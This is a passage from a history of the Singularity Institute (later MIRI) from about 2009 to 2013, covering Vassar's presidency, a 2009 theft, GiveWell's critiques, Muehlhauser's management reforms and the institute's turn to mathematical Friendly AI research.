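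Vassar's strongest qualification was probably that he had already raised money for the institute. According to his Lifeboat Foundation biography, he raised a $200,000 challenge grant in the summer of 2007. Vassar himself claimed only to have played a major part in arranging that year's matching funds. The biography's figure makes it more likely that the $400,000 the institute had announced included both the grant and the donations matching it, but the biography doesn't name the donors and may be based on Vassar's own account.

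In his introductory letter on MIRI's blog, Vassar promised to recruit more research fellows and to keep supporters better informed about research. He also wanted to survey experts on when advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be. He cited a study of machine superintelligence by Shane Legg as an example of the outside work he hoped to fund. Legg had won a prize from the institute's Canadian branch and would help found DeepMind the following year.

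The planned software for combining forecasts became a website, The Uncertain Future, which appeared around October 2009. Visitors entered their judgments about future technologies, and the program worked out what those judgments implied together and where they conflicted. The developers released its code in February 2011.

Vassar, the institute's new manager, told supporters that he would divide his time between Manhattan, where he lived with his wife, and Silicon Valley, where the institute was based.

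### The Visiting Fellows Program

The institute started its Visiting Fellows Program in 2009. Students and other young people lived and worked with the staff for a few months, usually on talks and papers related to AI. Anna Salamon, a researcher involved with the institute since at least 2008, advertised for more fellows that December in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (2009). People could apply at any time. A second call followed in May 2010.

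Many of the fellows had first heard of the institute through LessWrong, according to a page of accomplishments that Timelines quotes. Yudkowsky's essays attracted people, and the program gave them a reason to move to California and something to do there.

In *SIAI*, Reinhart reproduced the institute's list of its researchers' papers and talks for 2009. Salamon contributed to four of the ten: a paper on forecasting AI with four colleagues, an invited talk at the Santa Fe Institute, and two talks at that year's Summit. Carl Shulman wrote or co-wrote three papers, on arms control and machine ethics. Peter de Blanc, a visiting fellow, wrote a mathematical paper about ideal AI systems. Yudkowsky appears once, for a Summit talk, though he also finished the Sequences that April.

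The list is a real change from the institute's early years, when Yudkowsky was its only researcher, but it is modest as academic output. Four of the ten items were talks at conferences on computing and philosophy, and four were at the institute's own Summit. Vassar had promised this increase and can take some credit for it, but he inherited Salamon and several of her co-authors from Emerson's time, and they had begun the forecasting work before he took over.

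### Who did what in February 2011

Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell interviewed Jasen Murray and other staff in February 2011, and began by asking them to list everything the institute was doing. It isn't clear whether Vassar took part. The table combines the answers about work and pay from Karnofsky's notes.

| Person | Main work | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Vassar | Planning the Persistent Problems Group | $60,000 a year |
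| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Turning the Sequences into two books | $80,000 a year |
| Amy Willey Labenz | Chief operating officer | About $50,000 a year |
| Anna Salamon | Getting the institute's ideas published in academia | $36,000 a year |
| Carl Shulman | The same, with Salamon | Not given |
| Jasen Murray | Running the Fellows program | Room, board and $1,500 a month |
| Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk | Work for an AI conference that Google was hosting | Room, board and $1,500 a month each |

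The president earned three quarters of what the research fellow did. The four salaries came to $226,000, and the Fellows program cost about $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year. Together they made up about four fifths of the institute's annual spending of about $500,000.

The staff told Karnofsky that the program had "almost paid for itself" through donations. This is hard to take literally. The institute had raised between $250,000 and $450,000 in the past year, not counting Thiel's $250,000, and donations linked to the fellows would have had to make up roughly 40 to 70 percent of that. The program may have cost less earlier on, or the staff may have counted donations from anyone who gave after meeting a fellow.

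By then the program was about to end. The fellows, who were due to finish at the end of March, had been trying to model friendliness mathematically and to work out an unusual theory of how an ideal agent should make decisions. Some had also been thinking about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations. The institute planned to replace the program in June with a Rationality Boot Camp of about ten weeks, meant to teach people to think better rather than to produce papers.

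### The Persistent Problems Group

Vassar's own project had even less to do with AI. He wanted to assemble a panel of well-known experts to make sense of the research on practical subjects that people argue about but understand poorly, such as diet. The staff told Karnofsky that the panel would teach the public what the research had and hadn't established, and would demonstrate that there is such a thing as "skill at making sense of the world".

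Murray added a note to the record describing a more ambitious plan. As he understood it, the group would also run experiments, with established experts helping remotely and promising young scientists working full time. The young scientists would not have to teach or apply for grants, and they would work among colleagues who expected to do "revolutionary science". He assumed that drawing attention to AI safety was also a significant goal.

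The project fits Vassar's view, as reported by the Lifeboat Foundation, that society's collective intelligence had been dying since the First World War and that important progress would have to come from small groups. If he was right, showing that a small group can out-think a whole academic field would be very valuable, and nutrition is as good a field as any to try it on. The staff told Karnofsky that Vassar wanted to move the institute toward organizing good thinkers to solve important problems beyond AI.

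This surprised some of the institute's supporters. In the discussion under *SIAI*, one reader couldn't see what the group had to do with the institute's mission. Another pointed out that scientists already write survey papers and asked why this group would do it better. A third compared the idea to walking into rapidly revolving blades in the belief that "our rationality will protect us".

The question about survey papers was the most serious, because the plan depended on outsiders weighing evidence better than people who had spent their careers on it. The institute had little to support this beyond its own confidence. The staff seem to have been unsure where the project belonged, since they said it needed funding but might not operate as part of the institute. There is no sign that it ever started there.

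### The theft

In November 2009, the institute discovered that somebody had been stealing from it. It reported the loss for the year as $118,803, nearly 19 percent of its receipts and about two years of Vassar's salary.

Amy Willey Labenz, who had started as an intern that September, discovered the theft. Partly because of this, the institute hired her as chief compliance officer in December. It promoted her to chief operating officer in April 2010, and she was also executive producer of the Summits from 2010 to 2012. Timelines bases most of this on what Labenz told its editors in 2022, but her appointment in December 2009 also appears in the institute's own list of accomplishments from the time.

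Sources disagree about who was responsible. The 2009 tax return, quoted in Timelines, attributes the "misappropriation of assets" to a contractor. Muehlhauser (2012) wrote in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* that two former employees had stolen the money. The institute may have learned of a second person after it filed the return, and Muehlhauser may have used "employees" loosely to include contractors. A second person might also explain why a police report in a local newspaper that December put the loss at only $51,000.

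The problem was that too few people were checking the institute's bank accounts. Afterward, the institute gave board members online access so they could check transactions at any time, and the board began reviewing transactions at its monthly meetings. By 2012, according to Muehlhauser, the institute had also merged some of its accounts so there were fewer to watch, and they were checked regularly by at least three staff members and a treasurer who was not on the staff or the board.

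These are ordinary precautions, and the institute could have taken most of them earlier. Vassar had been managing it for about nine months when Labenz found the theft, long enough to have asked who was checking the accounts. But it isn't known when the stealing began, and he may have inherited from Emerson the arrangement that made it possible. The board was also responsible, since it had evidently not been reviewing the transactions either.

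The institute handled the aftermath better. The board discussed whether to disclose the theft, and expected donors to punish it if it did. In the comments under *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, someone who had evidently been at the meeting gave the board's reasons for disclosing it. The board did not want secrets that others could expose, and it thought it owed donors honesty. The commenter had also read that people who steal from charities often move through several before one is willing to face the embarrassment of reporting them.

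The institute pressed criminal charges and released few details while the case was open. One reader of Reinhart's study thought it should have released more. He asked for the police report and the contractor's contract, and suspected the institute of hiding information to avoid embarrassment. Another recalled that Vassar had emailed supporters about the theft in December 2009, so the institute had at least not waited for someone to find the figure in a tax return.

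In the first half of 2012 the institute won stipulated judgments (court orders on terms both sides have accepted) against two people for the full amounts they had taken. By July it had recovered only several thousand dollars. More than two and a half years after Labenz's discovery, its books were still too disorganized for an independent audit, and it was only then hiring a bookkeeper.

One supporter argued that stealing code is not much harder than stealing money, and that anyone studying how to build dangerous AI should have security comparable to that of a laboratory handling the deadliest viruses. Others replied that Yudkowsky's research was separate from the rest of the institute, that people more often accused him of too much secrecy than too little, and that the institute was not building an AI at the time. There was therefore no immediate danger, but the institute still hoped to assemble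 a team to build one, and the same board would have overseen it.

### GiveWell's doubts

Karnofsky first gave his opinion of the institute in June 2010, after talking to Vassar. He thought the risks and benefits of AI were enormous and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. He admired Vassar and the community around the institute for thinking critically about how to do as much good as possible. But he wrote on GiveWell's blog that he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors.

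Karnofsky explained why in the comments that August. Some supporters argued that even a tiny chance of preventing human extinction was worth paying for. Karnofsky agreed when there were good grounds for the estimate, and said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths, but he had no such grounds in the institute's case. He compared donating to the institute with giving in to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your money and promises an enormous reward. You think the stranger is lying, but if the promised reward is big enough, its expected value seems to justify paying, even at the lowest probability you can honestly assign.

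By February 2011 his doubts were mostly about the staff. He told them that if they really had rare insight and were unusually rational, they should be able to produce something outsiders would recognize as impressive, such as patents, products or publications in relevant fields. Their existing publications were mostly in philosophy. He suggested they develop something harmless, like speech recognition or translation software, which would earn money and test their abilities.

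According to Karnofsky's notes, the staff gave several answers. They were already trying to publish more in academic journals, and the Persistent Problems Group would be another way to prove themselves. They were wary of commercial work because a useful advance in AI might help somebody else build a dangerous machine first. They had also changed course several times. Yudkowsky, for instance, had been designing a programming language called Flare that might have become impressive, but he decided it was the wrong problem to work on.

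The last answer was weak because the institute had canceled Flare in 2003. That answer might explain why the institute had little to show from its early years, but not from Vassar's. The worry about helping a competitor was more reasonable, although a translation program seems unlikely to have brought anyone much closer to a superintelligence. The two sides agreed that donors should not give on the strength of a tiny probability.

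Karnofsky also asked what the institute would do with more money. The staff replied that they had no immediate plans for it, but mentioned better living and working quarters, Vassar's group, and a project to build a Friendly AI that might eventually cost several million dollars a year. The institute was nonetheless asking the public for money. It had finished a $125,000 matching challenge a few weeks before and would launch another that summer. In January 2012, the month Vassar left, Karnofsky wrote that its representatives had since told him they could use more funding but had shown no interest in explaining how.

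### Recruiter and manager

The institute's income rose by more than 40 percent from 2009 to 2010, if the figures are comparable. Tallinn became a donor in this period and Thiel kept giving. Muehlhauser later credited the Summit with bringing in Tomer Kagan, who became a donor and a board member. Vassar was the institute's public face for much of this time and had a record of raising money before he became president. He surely deserves some credit, but Yudkowsky's writing and conversation did more to convince Tallinn, and no donor is known to have named Vassar as the reason for giving.

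The interns may have mattered more to the institute's future than the money did. Labenz arrived in September 2009 and was chief operating officer seven months later. Luke Muehlhauser started as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by November. Vassar may not have chosen them himself, but under him a capable newcomer could gain real responsibility within a year.

Muehlhauser also criticized how the institute was run. In a comment quoted by Timelines, he recalled that when he began his internship he felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate, because he could see the institute from the inside and "it wasn't pretty". The following year, Karnofsky published a much longer critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Muehlhauser reviewed a draft and agreed with many of the complaints, "especially re: past organizational competence". He wrote separately that the institute's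 leaders had often been irrational about developing the organization.

Muehlhauser's remarks need some discounting, because a new manager has an interest in making the old management look bad. But he was conceding the point to a critic whose good opinion could bring in donations, and most of what he said can be checked, since the theft, the unaudited books and the missing answer about funding are all matters of record. When the staff described Vassar's work in February 2011, they talked about a panel on nutrition, which also counts against him. They may have left out his routine duties because Karnofsky had asked about activities, but nobody else on their list was doing the president's job.

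Vassar's priorities are easier to defend than his management. Muehlhauser argued that the institute had concentrated on building a movement because it had neither the money nor the people for a serious research team. Such a team would need at least a few million dollars a year and very able mathematicians who cared about the problem, and the institute had to find both through public writing, conferences and personal contact. Vassar was reasonably well suited to that work. If the board mainly wanted a recruiter, its mistake was to leave so few other people to manage the institute.

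Yudkowsky was on that board throughout. In a comment in the 2012 discussion that is almost certainly his, he said he had never claimed any talent for management and had therefore kept looking for others to do it. He does not seem to have wanted credit for running the institute in these years, but as a director he shared responsibility for who ran it and how closely they were supervised.

### MetaMed

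Vassar's last months as president overlapped with Muehlhauser's first as executive director, and Vassar signed the institute's 2011 strategic plan. According to the website Edge, he was president until January 2012 and then co-founded MetaMed, a company that gave patients personalized medical advice, where he was chief science officer. He was still a voting member of the institute's board in 2014.

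MetaMed resembled a commercial version of the Persistent Problems Group. Its staff, several of them young people from LessWrong, read and evaluated the medical research on a client's condition. A literature review cost $25,000, and a personalized study could cost a few hundred thousand. Tallinn co-founded the company and Thiel put in $500,000, according to a 2015 Harper's article by Sam Frank, quoted in Timelines. That was twice what Thiel had given the institute in the year before Karnofsky's interview. Vassar told Frank that the company could save a great many lives, but that what mattered was the signal it would send: "Hey! Reason works!"

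## Luke Muehlhauser and the management reforms of 2011 and 2012

Luke Muehlhauser was living in Los Angeles in early 2011 and assumed he wasn't special enough to apply to the Singularity Institute, even as an unpaid visiting fellow. Louie Helm, one of its volunteers, called him on Skype and persuaded him to apply. Muehlhauser started as an intern in April, became a paid researcher in September and took over as executive director in November, with no management experience. By summer 2012, he and Helm had given the institute a strategic plan, a working donor database and several other basics that most charities of its age already have.

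### An intern takes over

The institute needed a new manager because Vassar was starting his medical company. Some months earlier, he had suggested that the institute stop paying him, and for the time being he retained the title of president and kept making contacts for it. Muehlhauser told supporters that somebody had to run the organization and that he was "the favorite choice for the job".

Within hours of his appointment, Muehlhauser asked LessWrong readers to send him questions. One reader asked whether so many staff changes were a sign of trouble. Jasen Murray, who ran the Fellows program, had resigned at the end of the summer, and the institute had just hired Helm as director of development. Another asked whether it would look bad to have a recent intern in charge. Muehlhauser was not worried. He thought the institute should put people wherever they could do the most good, however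 long they had been there.

### The strategic plan

Muehlhauser's main achievement before the promotion was the institute's first strategic plan. He spent more than a hundred hours on it as an intern, and others spent dozens more. The institute thanked its staff and volunteers for their work, "especially Louie Helm and Luke Muehlhauser". The board ratified the plan in August 2011.

The staff had tried to write a plan before Muehlhauser and Helm finished the institute's first one. Someone who had evidently worked with the staff recalled several attempts, which took between 400 and 1,800 hours in total. Each time, the staff decided that the document was taking too long to be worth finishing. They came away with a shared understanding of the institute's options that they found hard to explain to anyone else.

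The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) has three parts: solving research problems in Friendly AI, attracting people and money, and improving the organization. The third part, which is the most specific, calls for the institute to publish its tax returns and several formal policies, have an independent accountant audit its books, bring in five independent board members, and ask employees to keep work logs. The institute would also hand its rationality training to a new organization so that it could concentrate on AI.

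The plan also covered what the institute would do with more money, which its staff had been unable to explain well in February. If fundraising stayed level, Yudkowsky would finish his rationality books and return to research. With another $500,000, the institute would hire two more full-time researchers, offer large prizes for solving important problems, and run a two-week summer program for young people who had excelled in mathematics or computing contests. One donor had given $500 in January and was then put off by the published interview with GiveWell. After reading the plan, the donor gave another $500.

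In July 2012 Muehlhauser reviewed the plan goal by goal and found the institute a bit behind where he had hoped. It had done best on outreach and organization. The new rationality group, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), had its own tax exemption and was running retreats. He thought setting up CFAR was perhaps the most impressive thing the institute had done all year, and he blamed most of the delays elsewhere on the effort this took. The institute had also carried out six of the nine transparency measures, arranged lines of credit and begun to advertise its vacancies.

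The Singularity Institute had dropped the goal of five independent directors because Muehlhauser had heard too many stories about large boards that could not get anything done. This would be a good reason to avoid a board of fifteen, but five is not many, and independent directors are the people best placed to question a manager or a founder.

Research was further behind. The institute had taken on half a dozen research associates and nearly a dozen remote researchers, but it had done little to estimate the risk from AI, and Muehlhauser said he had never expected it to solve open problems by the end of 2012. Yudkowsky's books were on hold. The institute had not applied for grants because Muehlhauser thought it still needed some fixing before applying was worthwhile. Money was short, and one donor had failed to pay a $46,000 pledge despite repeated reminders. Muehlhauser remarked that reforming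 a charity is slow and sometimes costly but doesn't excite donors.

Muehlhauser was assessing his own work, since he had helped write the plan and then carried it out. But he reported failures as well as successes, and readers could check many of the entries themselves.

### Karnofsky's criticisms and the replies

Two months before that review, on May 11, 2012, Karnofsky had published his long critique on LessWrong. He advised donors not to give to the institute for now, writing that this was "likely better for its mission than donating to it". He did not want to leave the institute without any money, and he suggested that people who cared about the cause put their gifts in a fund for later use.

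About half of the critique is about AI, and his low opinion of the organization partly depends on it. He made three objections to the institute's argument:

- An AI designed to have benevolent goals would still be extremely dangerous, because its designers would be relying on a complex theory that nobody had tested by experiment.
- The institute had ignored the possibility of an AI that works as a tool. Google Maps, for example, finds a good route and displays it, but leaves the driver to decide whether to take it.
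- The institute's picture of the future depended on several specific assumptions that were unlikely all to be true.

He then gave six reasons to doubt the institute's competence. Muehlhauser had already conceded much of this, and he answered the rest that July in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*.

Karnofsky's first reason was that the institute argued badly. He had examined a very large share of its public writing without finding a clear answer to any of his three objections. Since the institute wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI, he counted this against its general competence. Muehlhauser agreed that its arguments were often vague. He said few people could write them up well and would accept a charity's salary, and that critics had proposed so many "obvious" solutions that the institute could not have answered each in advance. This is a fair defense for not having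 addressed tool AI, which few well-known writers on AI had suggested, but it doesn't explain why the main argument was still unclear after more than a decade.

Karnofsky also still thought the institute lacked impressive endorsements. Supporters had mentioned Thiel and Kurzweil to him, but he had watched both men speak at Singularity Summits and had the impression that they disagreed with the institute. Muehlhauser granted that the institute lacked good endorsements, and said that to his knowledge it hadn't tried very hard to get them. He pointed out that the leading AI textbook gave several pages to AI risk and Friendly AI.

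The third complaint was about feedback. A charity can carry on for years without finding out that it is ineffective, whereas a company with a bad product loses customers. Karnofsky repeated his 2011 request for achievements that outsiders could recognize. He welcomed the strategic plan and the new monthly reports, but the only targets he saw were either very basic, such as designing a website, or very vague, such as publishing more papers. Muehlhauser agreed that the institute should test itself where it could, but he thought that commercial products would be a distraction and that forecasts about the next thirty years could not be tested quickly. He weakened this excuse considerably by admitting that the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research group at Oxford, had the same difficulty and more accomplishments that outsiders recognized.

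Karnofsky's fourth reason was that the staff seemed to think, without good evidence, that they were unusually rational. He had read and enjoyed most of the Sequences, but he compared them to essays on what makes a good basketball player, which don't show that the author can play. He worried that people who believed this about themselves would dismiss their critics as less rational and hire only those who already agreed with them. Muehlhauser answered that rationality is only a weak predictor of success, much weaker than, for example, inheriting a billion dollars. He still thought the staff were more rational than most people, but conceded that they, himself included, had often overestimated themselves.

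The remaining two reasons were the 2009 theft and the gap between the institute's aims and its activities. The staff seemed to spend most of their time on blog posts, rationality training and popular books, and very little on Friendly AI theory. Muehlhauser replied that the institute had needed to build a movement before it could pay for a research team.

Karnofsky praised the staff's sincerity and considered the new executive director and development director a step forward. He also promised to read up to 50,000 words of official replies. Muehlhauser designated three, totaling 13,940 words. Karnofsky thanked him but still disagreed about the standard to apply. Muehlhauser mainly compared the institute with other groups working on AI risk, while Karnofsky compared it with anything else a donor might support. Karnofsky argued that the broader an organization's mission, the more impressive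 its team had to be.

### Eighteen changes

In one of the three official replies, a comment under the critique, Muehlhauser listed eighteen ways the institute had changed since September 2011, the month it hired him and Helm. The table shows half of them and how far an outsider could check each one.

| Subject | Before September 2011 | May 2012 | Open to checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic plan | None | A plan approved by the board | Yes, it is public |
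| Progress reports | Very little communication | Monthly reports and three rounds of questions and answers | Yes, they were public |
| Publications | Very few in peer-reviewed outlets | More due in 2012 than in all past years combined | Yes, by counting them |
| Research problems | No list | A long list with references | Yes, it was public |
| Outside collaborators | Staff did nearly all the work | Remote collaborators did most of it | Partly, where papers credit them |
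| Accounts | Institute ignored its accountant's advice | Following the advice and looking for a bookkeeper | Partly, through tax returns and audits |
| Donor database | None, or a very broken one | A comprehensive one | No |
| Management of staff | Very little | Muehlhauser monitored every project and met regularly with each person | No |
| Work logs | None | Staff shared theirs with Muehlhauser, who shared his with them and the board | No |

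Outsiders could confirm the items on the list that produced a public document, but the evidence for the internal ones is mainly Muehlhauser's own account. Still, the people best able to contradict him were reading the same discussion, and Yudkowsky replied, objecting only to what the list might imply about money.

The break in September 2011 seems to have been less sharp than the list implies. In its August strategic plan, the institute promised to keep its donor database updated, so some kind of database must already have existed. Muehlhauser credited Amy Willey Labenz with other earlier improvements. She had given the institute a proper board and officers, with monthly board meetings from February 2010 and monthly financial reports from that December. She had also looked for Summit sponsors and helped to end programs that cost more than they were worth.

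The state of the database also reflects badly on earlier managers. Emerson's job had included relationship fundraising, which is very hard without good records. Either he never set up a lasting system for keeping them, or the institute failed to maintain it after he left.

Working with remote collaborators was perhaps the reform that most changed the institute's daily work. In May 2012, Muehlhauser had a dozen papers in development. He directed each step and would write the final drafts, but remote researchers did most of the other work, so he expected to put in only 5 to 20 percent of the hours. This produced papers cheaply and freed the staff for work that only they could do.

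The accounts were still not ready for an audit in July, and Muehlhauser said the institute could not afford one without more donations. He offered to reserve gifts for an audit if donors asked. The tax authorities were separately auditing the institute for 2010, and he said it was in the process of passing.

Muehlhauser wrote that the list as a whole showed the institute "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function".

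### *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*

Yudkowsky replied that the institute could not have made these improvements without more money than it had received in earlier years. Muehlhauser doubted it. The list of research problems had taken him 16 hours, and several websites and bibliographies had taken 10 to 25 hours each. Work logs, monthly reports and staff dinners cost very little. He thought even the research papers and better bookkeeping cost less than things the institute had already paid for, such as Goertzel's research or apartments in downtown Berkeley for visiting fellows.

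Yudkowsky answered with a short list of things that had cost money: Labenz, Muehlhauser, Helm, CFAR, and "trying things until something worked". Muehlhauser's reply was unusually frank for an employee writing publicly about his own organization. He said he had solved almost every problem by reading what experts recommended, consulting people who had solved it before, and doing what they said. When he called the institute's advisers, most of them were pleased and told him that nobody at the institute had ever asked for their advice. He wrote that the database, the logs, the expense tracking and the bookkeeping all came straight from a beginner's guide to running a charity. For many of these things, he said, the barrier had been "a gap in general rationality" rather than a lack of money.

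The guide was *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*. In *You need to read Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*, David Gerard (2012) seconded Muehlhauser's recommendation, urging the book on anyone with a good cause and a second person willing to help. Gerard had watched two Wikimedia charities and an Australian music association struggle in the same way. In his experience, small charities often take years to change from a group of enthusiasts into a professionally staffed organization, and everyone involved feels stupid afterward because the changes seem so obvious. He therefore considered the institute's lost decade quite normal.

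One LessWrong reader guessed that the institute had been run well below the average for charities that survive, but about average or slightly better for all charities that people start. Most badly run charities close before anyone writes about them, and Thiel's funding kept this one going. That seems right, and it means that the institute lasted through ten years of poor administration partly because its donors were generous.

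Gerard then reported that Yudkowsky had seen his post and replied that he had read the same book in 2000, while founding the institute. Muehlhauser quoted Yudkowsky as remembering that he read it "before starting the Singularity Institute in 2000", but pointed out that the first edition came out in 2001, so this must be wrong. Yudkowsky may have read it a year later than he remembered, or confused it with a similar book. Either way, he had probably known for about a decade that such guides existed. Muehlhauser agreed that Yudkowsky had followed some of the advice, since the institute had applied for its tax exemption, but added that a how-to book doesn't help much unless you follow it.

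The programmer and political activist Aaron Swartz soon used the story as an example in *What are the optimal biases to overcome?* (2012). He argued that people who want to be more rational spend too much time on the errors that psychologists study in laboratories and too little on everyday ones. According to Swartz, Muehlhauser had done more for Yudkowsky's goals than Yudkowsky ever did, because Muehlhauser bought the book and followed it. Swartz said that Yudkowsky readily agreed with the comparison.

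The lesson is sensible, but Swartz oversimplified the history. Yudkowsky said he had read the book himself, which Swartz left out, and Swartz wrote as though only two people had ever tried to run the institute. Emerson and Vassar had managed it for more than seven years between them, and they had not introduced these routines either.

### What had been missing

People at the institute could easily get knowledge, but they did not always know which kind they lacked. According to the insider who described the abandoned plans, Anna Salamon read beginners' guides while she ran the Fellows program and tried to apply them. She chose books about managing people and being productive, because those were the weaknesses she had noticed, rather than books about running a nonprofit. She also went out of her way to ask people she knew for advice, which qualifies Muehlhauser's picture of an institute that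 never asked anybody for help. The same person thought Vassar relied mostly on his earlier business experience and was close to burning out.

Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky were answering different questions about money. The institute could have afforded a donor database in 2010, since by the figures its staff gave Karnofsky it was raising at least as much as it spent. Yudkowsky explained later in the discussion that donations had kept the institute going long enough to find Muehlhauser, and to pay him for a while before anyone knew he would become executive director. He said he had not meant to blame everything on a lack of funds. Both men could be right, because most of the reforms were cheap but the institute needed money to employ someone who would carry them out.

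Gerard concluded that the institute had lacked somebody with Muehlhauser's drive. In the discussion under the original version of Swartz's essay *What are the optimal biases to overcome*, a reader mentioned hearing that Muehlhauser worked 60 hours a week and that Yudkowsky found it hard to be productive for more than four hours a day. Muehlhauser wrote there that Yudkowsky had tired quickly from mental work since he was young, and had tried diet changes, exercise and vitamins without finding a cure. This helps explain why Yudkowsky did not do the administration, but not why Vassar, who was apparently working himself to exhaustion, did not do it either.

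The institute had had managers with formal authority since at least 2004. Emerson and Vassar had each held the top management post, and Labenz had started several reforms from a lower one. The important change in November 2011 was that the person in charge saw administration as a large part of the job.

The institute had given people little reason to think so before. Another insider recalled that the Fellows program awarded its members points for conference papers and popular LessWrong posts, but not for suggesting and making improvements to the organization. The only administrative work that earned points was cleaning the house or giving people rides. When this person offered to help with the organization directly, they were told that someone so competent should do something more useful, such as starting a business.

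Muehlhauser thought that it had never made sense for Yudkowsky to spend time on such work, but that Yudkowsky should have tried harder to find somebody who could do it well. The rest of the board deserves a share of that criticism, but also credit for giving the job to a newcomer who had shown he could finish things, and for keeping him in it after he criticized the institute in public. Muehlhauser reported that at the next board meeting nobody reprimanded him or even asked about his comments. After talking further with Yudkowsky, he decided that several seemingly avoidable mistakes had been harder to foresee than he had thought.

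### What the reforms left open about the research

Muehlhauser had changed his mind about academic journals soon after he arrived. In March 2011 he had argued on LessWrong that the institute should publish in them to gain credibility and interest other researchers. By November he thought this was usually a poor use of time. Journals took between four months and two years to publish a paper, much of the author's work went into polishing finished ideas, and good blog posts had more readers. Yet six months later, peer-reviewed publications were the first item on his list of improvements.

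Muehlhauser had good reasons to count papers, since critics kept asking for recognized achievements and donors could verify the number. But a higher count does not show that the papers are good, and by his own earlier argument it is not a very good measure of progress either.

There were few outside opinions of the institute's research, and they came mostly from friends. When Muehlhauser took questions in November 2011, one reader claimed that essentially no academics believed the institute was doing high-quality research. James Miller, an economist at Smith College who was writing a book on the singularity, replied that he did. Carl Shulman added that the philosopher David Chalmers considered the institute's work on decision theory, the study of how an ideal agent should choose, a major advance. But Chalmers was frustrated that the institute had not done more to explain the work to other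 academics.

By May 2012 Muehlhauser had contracted Rachael Briggs, a philosopher with a strong record in decision theory, to write up the institute's main result for a leading journal. The paper would finally let specialists judge the theory in a form they were used to.

One reader of the exchange over the manual worried that if the staff had ignored the standard books on running a charity, a field with real expertise, they might also be neglecting the basics when they disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. Another reader doubted that the two were closely related. The inference is fairly weak, because Yudkowsky had spent years studying AI and had never claimed to be good at management. But it is still a reason to have outside experts review the research, as Karnofsky wanted.

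Better administration could do little for the research by itself. The clearest sign of this was the list of open problems that Yudkowsky was supposed to write. In July 2012 Muehlhauser told supporters to expect a series of posts on these problems from late August, and in late September a reader was asking about it. More than a year later, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that he needed to describe the problems "as quickly as possible", perhaps with a first draft on Facebook. By then Muehlhauser, Helm and their colleague Malo Bourgon were handling all the administration and organizing workshops for the new mathematical research program.

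## How the institute turned to mathematical research, 2012 to 2015

In early 2012 the Singularity Institute taught rationality, ran a yearly conference and did some research. By April 2013 it had changed its name and kept only the research, which it planned to make mostly mathematical. Muehlhauser managed the change, but it also depended on a buyer for the conference, on problems Yudkowsky had been working on for years, and on a few young mathematicians, most of whom had jobs or studies elsewhere.

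### Selling the conference and the name

The institute gave up its rationality training first, as its 2011 plan had proposed. In May 2012 it announced the new organization's name, the Center for Applied Rationality.

In the middle of that year, Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded, offered to buy the Singularity Summit. The university ran courses on new technology for students and business leaders. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser's series of posts assessing the year, the institute provisionally decided to do less outreach when it entered the negotiations. It would have kept running the Summit if the sale had failed. The turn to research was therefore partly a response to the offer, and might have been slower without it.

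Singularity University (2012) announced the purchase on December 6. It also acquired the Singularity Institute brand and the singularity.org web address, and the institute agreed to change its name. The announcement gave no price. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) said that most of the money would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team", not toward daily expenses. Muehlhauser summed up the institute's first twelve years as "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". He thought the institute now had enough supporters to find qualified researchers among them, if it could afford to hire any. The newsletter thanked Vassar and Amy Willey Labenz by name for the Summit's success, but not Emerson, who had organized the early Summits.

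The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on January 30, 2013. MIRI (2013) explained that researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". It therefore modeled its new name on the bland names of university laboratories.

### Why mathematics

Muehlhauser and his colleagues spent dozens of hours on strategy between January and March 2013 and consulted more than twenty outside advisers. In the resulting plan, published in April, MIRI (2013) gave two reasons for doing less outreach. It wasn't clear that more publicity would achieve much, and Bostrom's group at Oxford and the new risk center at Cambridge had a prestige that MIRI could not match.

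The plan divided the open problems of Friendly AI into philosophy and mathematics. Nobody yet knew how to precisely state the philosophical problems, such as how to work out what people would value if they knew more and thought more clearly. The mathematical problems were clear enough for an outsider to start work on, and MIRI hoped the philosophical ones would eventually become mathematical too.

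MIRI's main argument was that mathematics would attract outside researchers more easily than AI strategy. Research on AI strategy rests on assumptions that many academics reject, and few people knew enough to do it well. A mathematician can enjoy a clearly stated problem without caring about AI. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, read and commented on a draft of MIRI's first result within hours of MIRI posting it. This was good evidence that mathematicians would look at the work, but not that they thought it would make AI safer.

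But an institute that picks problems because mathematicians like them may end up with problems that matter only to mathematicians. Muehlhauser had noticed a version of this problem by the end of the year, when he wrote that people who weren't thinking about Friendly AI could work all day on something very close to MIRI's interests and produce nothing useful to it. He still thought outsiders could solve many of the problems, but he wanted MIRI to employ people who had the larger purpose in mind.

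He doubted that MIRI would build most of a Friendly AI itself. He wanted the research to exist by the time somebody, probably a larger organization, was close to building a machine that needed it.

### The first workshop

The plan relied heavily on an experiment from the previous November. Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, both of Google, had met for a week at the institute's office in Berkeley. The institute mostly wanted to find out how large such a team should be and whether the problem was tractable. The four also got a significant result, which the institute had thought there was only a small chance of doing in one week.

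In 1936 the logician Alfred Tarski proved that no consistent formal language able to express ordinary arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence meaning "this sentence is false", which would be true if and only if it were false. MIRI (2013) reported that the participants had avoided many such paradoxes by using probabilities.

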